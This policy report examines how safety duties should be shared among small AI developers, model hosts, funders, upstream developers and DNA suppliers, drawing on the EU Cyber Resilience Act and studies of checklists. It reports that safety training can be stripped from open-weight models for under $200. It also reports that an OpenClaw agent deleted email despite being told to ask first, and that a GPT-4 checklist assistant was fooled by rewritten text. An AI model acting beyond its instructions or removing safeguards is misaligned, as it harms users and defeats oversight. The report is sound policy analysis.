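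A written record deters only developers who would be embarrassed by it. Some volunteers who remove a model's refusals believe they are doing a public service and would gladly state on the model card that the safety training is gone. The card would be accurate, but it would also help people who want such a model find it.

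## The case for placing duties on hosts, funders and upstream developers

Most small developers depend on better-equipped parties. They host their files on somebody else's website, usually start from somebody else's model, and often rely on a grant or donated computing time. A model card will not deter a volunteer who is proud of having removed a model's refusals, but the site hosting the files can restrict or remove them.

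The argument for placing the main duties on hosts, funders and upstream developers is that they have more knowledge, control and staff. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, writes that obligations should reflect a party's "actual knowledge and control". He criticizes many bills for assuming that one company develops a product, distributes it and can govern what happens afterwards, which is often untrue of open-source projects.

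Placing duties on hosts could also lower the total cost of safety checks. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 maintainers each need five hours to check whether their changes have damaged a model's safeguards, or 50,000 hours in all. If a host could build an automatic check in 2,000 hours and run it on every upload, the work would take 4% as long. The check would also cover uploads from careless maintainers.

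### Hosts

A host can add questions to its upload form, make users request access before they download a model, and take models down. Hugging Face lets authors turn on an access gate that requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept any terms. The author can approve requests automatically or one at a time. The virology students could use this gate to run roughly the level 2 check in Carter and Butchello's scheme for biological tools, without building anything.

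GPT-4chan is an early case of a host restricting a hobbyist's model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open model from EleutherAI on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He used bots running the model to post thousands of messages on the board and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face first left the model up, with the online demo switched off and warnings on the model card. After more criticism, it disabled downloads. By then users had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies were available elsewhere. The case shows that a host can act within days against a model that no compute threshold would catch, but also that copies can spread first if the host decides only after publication and has no clear rule to apply.

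Hosts have since written more detailed rules. Hugging Face's 2023 content policy emphasises consent and forbids content such as harassment, non-consensual sexual material and malware. The company can restrict or remove material that breaks the policy. It also scans uploaded files for malware, which is a precedent for automatic safety checks.

GitHub, where most agent tools are published, has explicitly allowed dual-use security research since 2021, but it can intervene if attackers are using a project to cause harm. It normally prefers to put the material behind a login and treats removal as a last resort. In 2024 it banned projects designed to make fake intimate images or disinformation.

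These rules mainly address illegal or abusive content and active attacks. They don't require developers to say whether they have tested a model's ability to help with weapons, so the students could probably upload their virology model without breaking any of them. Requiring uploaders to answer a few questions about hazardous training data and removed safeguards would fill much of this gap. The host could then hold flagged models for a few days for review.

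### Funders and computing centres

Funders can set conditions before a project starts and pay for the work those conditions require. For example, a funder could require a release plan from any group that trains on hazardous data, and include the cost of an outside test in the grant. Governments can also fund maintainers directly. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill included support for maintainers of critical open-source software.

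Public computing centres could attach similar conditions to machine time, but only some small developers need that time. If one data-centre chip sustains 10^14 operations per second, it would take about 2,000 years to train Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, so a group training a model on that scale has to request time on a supercomputer. The same chip would finish the virology students' fine-tuning in under seven hours. At $3 an hour, they could rent it for about $20 without submitting their plans to an allocation committee.

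A computing centre can see how many chips a job uses and for how long, but it can't easily tell virology protocols from court judgments unless it inspects the users' data. It would be better for the centre to ask groups about their data when they apply, and require them to report any change, than to monitor everyone's files.

### The company that trained the original model

The original developer chose the training data, ran the first safety tests and usually has more specialists than anyone who modifies the model later. It can pass on its test results, explain which changes are likely to weaken the safeguards and supply a separate filter for dangerous requests. It can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, as the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did with some viral data.

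EU law does little to help small developers get this information, because the AI Act's open-source exemption usually frees the original developer from documenting the model for them. The exemption is reasonable for a university, but a rich company could easily afford to publish a summary of its safety tests.

Voluntary disclosure is uneven. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models yet without any public assessment against its own safety framework. By contrast, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models the following month, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" threshold. Such a test is particularly useful to small developers because it covers some of the changes that they or their users might make.

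### Companies that make DNA

The protein designers have promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, so their promise depends on the companies that synthesise it. These companies can check for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer used.

The United States issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that meet its standards. These suppliers must:

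- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers' identities
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, including up to five years without federal funding.

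This arrangement suits small AI developers because the virology students would not have to inspect every user of their model. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so somebody who downloads the model and has no federal grant can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the duty to every supplier, and bills in both chambers provide a basis for this.

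Screening also cannot stop every kind of harm. Criminals can commit fraud or break into computers without ordering any physical material, so cyberattack models need other safeguards. Even in biology, screeners have to recognise dangerous AI-designed sequences that may look unlike anything in nature.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the most developed legal example of matching duties to roles. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. It covers programs that users install and run themselves, including many agent tools, but usually not services that run entirely on a company's servers.

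The European Commission published guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the person responsible for open-source software is whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. People who only contribute code are not responsible for it.

An individual who gives software away is outside the Act. A maintainer can include a donation link, even if donations exceed the costs, and sell training or advice separately without coming under it. But one who charges for the software, or in effect requires a donation to use it, becomes a "manufacturer". Manufacturers must assess security risks, test their products regularly and, in most cases, handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, which is longer than many doctoral students stay at a university.

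If a company builds a volunteer's free tool into a commercial product, the company is responsible for the product's security and must check the tool with due care. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer about it and share any fix it has written. These duties spare the volunteer the paperwork and give them some help with fixing flaws.

The Act also created the role of "open-source software steward", which falls between volunteer and manufacturer. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* gives the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as likely examples. An individual cannot be a steward, but a university that maintains a widely used agent tool might be one.

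OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* sets out the duties:

- **Security policy.** The steward must document how it encourages secure development and how developers handle vulnerabilities.
- **Cooperation.** It must work with the national authorities that enforce the Act and give them the policy if they make a reasoned request.
- **Exploited vulnerabilities.** If the steward takes part in developing the software, it must report any flaw that it knows attackers are using. It has 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix becomes available for a final report.
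- **Severe incidents.** If a serious security incident affects systems that the steward provides for development, it must report within the same 24 and 72 hours, then send a final report within a month of the second notice. It must also inform affected users.

An organisation that provides only governance or community support has no duty to report. Manufacturers began reporting on 11 September 2026, but *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, confirms that stewards do not start until 11 December 2027.

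The European Commission says stewards do not face administrative fines, although authorities can require them to correct a failure. Manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026).

| Role | Main duties | Starting date | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual who gives software away | None | None | None |
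| Steward | Security policy, cooperation, some reporting | 11 December 2027 | None |
| Manufacturer | Secure design, risk assessment, handling vulnerabilities, reporting | Reporting: 11 September 2026; most other duties: 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

The main weakness is that many projects will have no steward. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) calls this "absolutely fine", since not every maintainer wants to take on the role or work with an organisation that would. But if no company uses the tool commercially either, nobody has a legal duty to look after its security.

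It is also unclear who counts as a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the guidance for not exempting organisations that provide only incidental support. The Act's recitals count hosting source code as support, but a steward must also keep specific products viable, so a general host like GitHub is probably not a steward of every project it stores.

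The Act is a better template for rules on agent tools than for rules on model weights. Its duties concern security flaws, which a maintainer can fix in a new version. Releasing a new version of a model does not remove dangerous knowledge from copies people have already downloaded. A steward may also never learn that somebody has misused a model on a private computer, so a duty to report misuse would produce few reports. Similar legislation for models would have to rely more on checks before release.

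### California's age-signal law

California had to correct a law that placed a duty on the wrong people. Governor Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). From January 2027, the law requires operating-system providers to collect a user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. The operating system then tells applications which of four age groups the user belongs to, from under 13 to adult.

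This is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but the law defined a provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system, according to *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* in Tom's Hardware. That included volunteers who publish versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. Slater adds that the law seemed to make people responsible for the age signal even if they had only written code that someone else put into an operating system.

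California's legislature passed a revision, AB 1856, in August 2026. It exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. It also clarifies that the law covers complete consumer products, not their components. Colorado has taken a similar approach. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the changes but still considers the underlying California law unconstitutional.

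The exemption may be too broad. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it excludes the distributor instead of the particular product, so Microsoft or Google could argue that publishing one open-source application exempts the whole company. At the end of August, the bill had not yet reached the governor and no court had settled the question. An exemption for small AI developers should instead cover a particular release, so that a large company could not escape its duties for one model by giving away another.

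### Can developers simply go elsewhere?

The obvious objection to relying on hosts is that people can move their files. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, and users soon uploaded many of the removed models to Hugging Face. A developer who cannot use any large host can still share files directly between users' computers, which no single company can stop.

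Moving a model off the main hosting sites still reduces its audience, because many people look only there, and a casual user may not bother to find an obscure copy or may not trust it. Host rules are therefore useful against impulsive misuse but much less useful against a determined group. For the most dangerous biological models, this makes DNA screening a valuable second barrier, since it still works after the files have moved.

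Critics also worry that hosts will become private regulators. Civitai changed its rules partly because of pressure from payment companies, which are unelected and have little reason to consider the value of research. Hosts could also remove useful work by mistake. Safety researchers sometimes publish models with deliberately damaged safeguards so that others can study them, and an automatic filter might confuse these with models made for misuse.

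Good procedures would reduce this danger but not remove it. Hosts can publish their rules, explain each decision and have a person review appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict content, and requires most larger platforms to have a complaints system. For models that may be dangerous but are not illegal, a temporary access gate would often be better than removal because honest researchers could still get a copy.

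Upstream companies cannot foresee every change to their models. OpenAI could test how much biology its own specialists could add to gpt-oss, but it could not test the effect of data that did not yet exist. The American Action Forum notes that fine-tuning makes it hard to say where a model's development ends, and that responsibility for harm is spread among the original developer, application companies and users.

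It therefore makes sense to require large upstream companies to test how cheap and predictable changes affect their models, publish the results and warn modifiers of any problems. Holding them responsible for every later version would go too far, since it could lead them to stop publishing weights, as critics of California's SB 1047 feared.

### What the maintainer still has to do

Some duties have to stay with the small developer because nobody else knows enough to carry them out. Hugging Face receives the model's weights and whatever description the author provides. Only the virology students know that they trained their model on virology protocols, and the volunteer may be the only person who knows that they set out to remove a model's refusals. These developers should answer the triage questions truthfully and say what they changed, even if somebody else does the testing.

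The students also decide whether to publish, so they have to hold back a flagged model until a better-equipped party provides a qualified reviewer.

Maintainers of agent tools have control for longer, because they can change the software after release. GitHub cannot sensibly decide whether each tool should ask before deleting files, so the maintainer should choose safe defaults. The maintainer should also give people a private way to report security flaws. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an individual can voluntarily pass such a report to the authorities without taking on any new legal duties. A maintainer who no longer has time for the project can mark it as unmaintained, so that companies using it know they have to fix it themselves or find a replacement.

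## Can small teams produce dangerous capabilities?

Safety duties for small developers are justified only if those developers can produce something dangerous. People who would exempt developers based on size think small developers rarely do, while people who favour capability-based duties think they do often enough to plan for. The evidence differs greatly between general models trained from scratch, modified open-weight models, specialised scientific models and agent tools. The important quantity in each case is marginal risk, meaning the risk the small developer added.

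### Training a general model from scratch

Most academics have little computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports that the typical academic AI researcher surveyed that April could use four GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for days at a time. If each chip sustains 10^14 operations per second, four perform about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly two million times as much.

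The survey reached people by word of mouth and social media, so it is only a rough guide. Some universities have much better equipment. In 2026 a Stanford team used 192 data-centre chips for one training campaign, according to Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026). But AI companies can spend far more on computing than universities do. According to BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026), the largest academic computing commitment in American history is $457 million over ten years, for a centre in Texas. Anthropic's computing bill between July and September 2026 was almost $10 billion, or about $457 million every four days, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

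Marin is probably the best test of how far an academic project can get. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for the nonprofit Open Athena. In 2025 the project trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). By September 2026 it had ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

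In November this team finished the main training of a far larger model on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, as Dial (2026) describes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Marin's training run uses about 40% of the computing power that the Swiss universities used for Apertus, and 200 times less than Grok 4. It also needed a wealthy donor, the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, to provide the computing time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) acknowledges that most academic labs cannot reach this scale.

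The clearest measurement of Marin's lag comes from Snowball, a smaller model it released in October. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and it must be further behind the best models of any size. Snowball is about as capable overall as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which stayed below the company's "High" threshold even in a worst-case test. This makes a serious new hazard unlikely, though it doesn't prove that Snowball is safe.

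Training a general model at a university adds very little risk now, because anyone who wants a more capable model can download one. Better methods could change this. Snowball used a tenth of the compute of Marin's own 32-billion-parameter model and beat it on the tests Marin had originally used for that model. But companies benefit from better methods too, so universities may build models with today's dangerous abilities without ever getting close to the frontier.

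### Modifying a strong open-weight model

A volunteer who downloads a model avoids nearly all of this expense. The model's capability depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and there are several recent estimates of this gap.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368.

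Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability and averages the lag over 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a separate estimate for cyberattack skills.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best model in December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
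| General ability, best American model in December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may make open-weight models look slightly better than they are. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even so, a volunteer can start from a model that was close to the best available less than a year ago.

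The volunteer can also weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless instructions. Meta's Llama 2 then complied with about 16% of harmful test requests, up from less than 1%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from about 5% to roughly 30%.

Deliberately removing safety training works better and costs little. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone it in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's general abilities. Those models are old, but the problem has lasted. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that new ways around safeguards were appearing about as fast as the safeguards improved.

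Removing a model's refusals does not add abilities, so a model that knows nothing useful about making a weapon will still give useless answers. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could and compared the result with open-weight models from other companies. It found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available but would not advance it substantially. OpenAI had specialists and plenty of compute, so most small teams working from the same model would probably add less. However, this test used a 2025 model, and the same effort on a stronger one could have a different result.

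Open-weight models already have some worrying cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai created that ability, and a hobbyist who compressed the model would only make it easier to access.

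So far there is no sign of a general surge in harm to the public. Epoch AI found in October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than they had been in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But its survey of adults could easily miss attacks on companies, and the comparison spans only four months.

For most modified models, then, the original company accounts for nearly all the risk, with two important exceptions. The first person to publish a version of a powerful new model without its refusals may add considerable risk, because people who could not have removed them can now use it, though the fiftieth person to do so adds almost nothing. A team may also add considerable risk by training the model on hazardous material that its earlier training had not covered well, as the virology students might.

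### Specialised scientific models

University groups are much closer to the frontier in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, and finds that universities produced the vast majority. Companies made more of the best-known ones. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. One chip sustaining 10^14 operations per second would finish the smallest run in about 17 minutes. Epoch AI thinks data quality and availability limit these models more than compute does.

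An academic group may soon need even less compute. Open Athena says its MarinDNA project produced a genetic model competitive with Evo 2 using about 1,980 times less compute. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so MarinDNA needed about 10^21. The typical academic in the 2024 survey, with four chips, could do that in about a month. MarinDNA is built to read DNA and score genetic variants, which is far from designing a virus, but the result shows that a compute threshold gives little protection in this field.

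Few developers of biological AI models take precautions. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) surveyed more than 360 models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards, such as filtered training data or limits on access. The newer Epoch AI survey has a similar overall figure, 3.2%, but much of that comes from large language models such as GPT-5.2. Among the other models, only 1.4% (about 17) had a documented safeguard. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release.

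These percentages may understate how many models have safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to pick out the relevant papers from about 34,000 and extract the details. Its staff checked every safeguard the language models found, but did not check most of the surveyed models for safeguards that the language models had missed. Developers may also have taken precautions without describing them in a paper. The surveys show that precautions are rare, but not how many of the unprotected models are dangerous. A model that predicts how a heart drug binds to a protein, for example, probably needs no safeguard.

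A case from 2022 shows how quickly a small team can put a useful model to a potentially dangerous use. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that proposed new drugs and avoided toxic ones. After a Swiss government laboratory asked the company to consider how people might misuse such software, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues set it to look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many molecules the researchers did not recognise.

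Nobody made any of the molecules. Some of the predictions were surely wrong, and a person who wanted to use one would still need to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients and handle it safely. VX has been public knowledge for decades, so rediscovering it added nothing. The unfamiliar molecules could matter more, since inspectors and suppliers look for known weapons and their ingredients. The company had not recognised this danger in its product before the laboratory's invitation, which is a good reason to ask small teams about misuse early.

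Academic groups have also developed capabilities that nobody had before. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute used versions of the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built several hundred designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and the experiment needed expert biologists and a laboratory as well as a model.

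Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* lists other limits on the technology, including poor data and models' inability to go beyond that data. These limits make a catastrophe from the average university model very unlikely. Still, a small team is most likely to add something both new and serious in specialised biology, because there may be no stronger model to download instead, so the size argument is weakest there. The virology students should worry more about whether their protocols contain anything hard to find elsewhere than about the size of their model.

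### OpenClaw and other agent tools

OpenClaw shows how widely one programmer's agent software can spread. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025, when it had a different name. Users installed it on their own computers, connected it to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and gave it instructions through chat apps. It could read their email, browse the web and run commands. By the end of January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

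Security problems appeared almost immediately:

- Researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take control of OpenClaw if its user clicked on a malicious link. The project fixed it in late January.
- Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, counted more than 21,000 installations that strangers could reach online.
- Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in the project's public library and found that 341 were malicious. Many tried to steal passwords or cryptocurrency.
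- Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported in February that the agent had started deleting email despite an instruction to ask first.

Anthropic and OpenAI already offered agents that could run commands, but Steinberger's OpenClaw gave a powerful agent broad access to the private accounts of many people who did not know how to secure it. He did this without making the underlying models more capable. Most of the resulting danger fell on those users, whereas a hazardous biological model mainly threatens strangers.

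The danger was also easier to reduce because the project could publish fixes, though users who never updated stayed exposed. In February, the project also began scanning add-ons for malware. Its experience supports requiring safe defaults and security reports for agent tools, which would not require testing whether the tools help people make weapons.

A biological model that only experts can run might become useful to beginners if an AI agent prepared the inputs and interpreted the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, is a preliminary look at this combination. A maintainer who connects an agent to such a model may add more risk than either original developer expected, even without training anything.

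### Sexual deepfakes

Small developers have already caused harm on a large scale by publishing image models that imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study for the Oxford Internet Institute, counted every model that Civitai's users had labelled "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. There were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads.

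Hawkins and colleagues examined popular versions of two families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged from the names and descriptions which ones imitated real people. Of the 2,083 that did, 96% imitated women. Many descriptions suggested that the models were meant for making sexual images, although the sites' rules restricted such images. Some of the women were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

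These models came mostly from individuals with ordinary equipment. A user with a good home computer could make one in about 15 minutes. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the 34,439 models. One account uploaded 975 of them, and almost half of the accounts uploaded just one each. Altogether, the models had earned only about $1,500 in tips.

The count leaves out models shared privately, and downloads do not show how people used the models. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. But one downloaded model can produce unlimited images, so the number of abusive images could be far larger than 14.9 million.

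The downloads suggest that each uploader's contribution mattered, even though anyone could easily make a similar model. Each model was downloaded about 430 times on average, and most of those users presumably had not made their own. Some people even paid others to make models for them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 14 months of paid requests on Civitai and finds that tools for steering AI models dominated the market. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reports that 86% of requests for deepfakes sought add-on models of this kind.

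The company behind the original image model also bears some responsibility. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight model. But Flux could not reliably produce a little-known woman's face until a small developer trained it on her photographs, and that training made the abuse possible.

Removing the models probably helped. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 after its 2025 ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter found just over 5,000 of them, about a tenth, on Hugging Face, with new names so vague that users needed a separate website to find them.

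None of this would trigger a frontier safety framework, whose thresholds concern weapons, large cyberattacks and similar catastrophes. Duties for small developers based only on those thresholds would not cover the one serious harm that individuals have demonstrably caused in large numbers.

### Measuring the added risk

For biological weapons, the best evidence would come from a controlled trial in which groups with different tools attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills. The nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial with 153 beginners in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that resembled steps in building a virus. About 5% of those with access to leading language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance could produce. The group with AI did somewhat better on most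 of the individual tasks, so AI may still provide a modest benefit.

The trial was careful, but it tested closed models from mid-2025, and people can now download stronger models. It also compared people who had AI with people who didn't. To measure what a small developer added to a model, researchers would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the original open-weight model and one with the modified version. The developer's contribution is the difference between the last two groups.

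Small differences are hard to detect. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the approximate number of people in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the success rates of the two groups. If the original model let 10% of people succeed and the modified version let 20% succeed, each group would need about 200 people. If the modified version let only 12% succeed, each would need more than 3,800. No university department could run such a trial for every student project, and a small trial that found "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the modification had no effect.

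Cheaper experiments would answer some of the other questions. Researchers can measure what an agent tool adds by running the same model with and without it on a simulated computer network, which requires no human participants. They could compare a specialised biological model's designs with those of existing tools in harmless organisms. For deepfakes, they could compare victims' reports before and after a hosting site bans the models used to make them, although many victims never find out about the deepfakes or never report them.

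Trials with people also take a long time to organise, and open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in a few months. It would make sense for a public institute to test each leading open-weight model soon after release, both as published and with its refusals removed. A small developer could then compare a modified version with a recent baseline, and researchers could save the large trials for models that seem well beyond that baseline.

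## Do reviews and checklists change what researchers do?

Some small teams can produce something dangerous, but reviewing their work is worth the trouble only if the review changes what they do. University committees, conference rules and model cards all depend on this. They could have four quite different effects:

- **Text produced.** Authors write an impact statement, a checklist answer or a model card.
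- **Projects altered.** They change the data, the methods or the safeguards.
- **Releases withheld.** They keep back or restrict a model, dataset or tool that they would otherwise have published.
- **Harm prevented.** Fewer people get hurt than would have without the review.

Most studies of reviews and checklists measure only changes in what researchers write, which are by far the easiest to measure. But virology students could write an excellent paragraph about misuse and then upload the same model weights they would have uploaded anyway.

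### Text produced

In the largest recent study of checklists, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the published checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on natural language processing. They classify 53% of authors as dismissing the potential risks of their work. This classification may be too harsh, because the checklist asks whether the paper discusses risks, and a paper on parsing sentences may have none worth discussing.

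Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why. Among 2,074 such explanations in the conference's main track, 44.9% were blank or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure, since "We release no data" is a complete answer. The authors who said they had not discussed risks and left the explanation blank, about one in six, are harder to excuse. Jinnath and Zhao believe authors knew that the conference would publish their answers. If so, knowing this did not make all of them careful, which weakens one of the main arguments for checklists.

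Earlier studies looked at the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of a sample of 300, covering which consequences authors mentioned and how specific and certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) assembles all 1,898 and compares them by subject, country and type of employer. Authors submitted these statements with finished papers, so they show what researchers were willing to write about but very little about what they did.

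Better feedback might produce better text. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare their checklist answers with their papers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Authors submitted 234 papers to it, and 78 people answered a survey. Over 70% of respondents said they would revise the paper or the checklist. In 40 cases authors used the assistant twice, and their explanations tended to be much longer the second time.

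Of the 52 people who described problems with the assistant, 20 complained about its mistakes. It was also easy to fool. When Goldberg and colleagues had a language model rewrite the explanations, the assistant became significantly more lenient even though the research hadn't changed. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer errors, but they would also invent more convincing explanations. The trial had no comparison group and relied on volunteers, so it can't show how much the assistant improved the papers.

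The main study of model cards is still *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which used data from October 2022, when Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Only about 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used keywords to detect which sections each of the 32,111 cards contained.

| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
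|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In their model cards, developers mostly described how they had trained the model and left out what might go wrong with it. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses warned about improper uses. Software automatically generated about 85% of the environmental sections. Automation is therefore an effective way to fill a section, but it would not help with warnings about misuse unless the software had information about the particular model.

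Cards may have improved since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation results in over 90% and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. However, 100 cards are a tiny sample of those on the site, and the two studies counted sections differently.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team tracked downloads for three weeks before and after, and compared them with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group. The second result may reflect the Thanksgiving holiday, but the experiment was too small to tell.

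More downloads would give a developer a reason to spend 40 minutes on a card, but they are not a safety benefit. If a clear card attracts more people to a hazardous model, it could increase the danger. The experiment did not test whether users who read a card behaved more carefully.

### Projects altered

The best evidence on whether researchers change their projects comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They used the fact that ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. ICLR had rejected 1,857 of these or the authors had withdrawn them, and the team traced 446 to a later public version. They then read both versions to see what the authors had done about the reviewer's concern:

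- In 217 cases (49%), nothing relevant had changed.
- In 153 cases (34%), the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms.
- In 76 cases (17%), they had changed the methods or procedures. Some removed details that identified people, added safety tests or restricted access to data.

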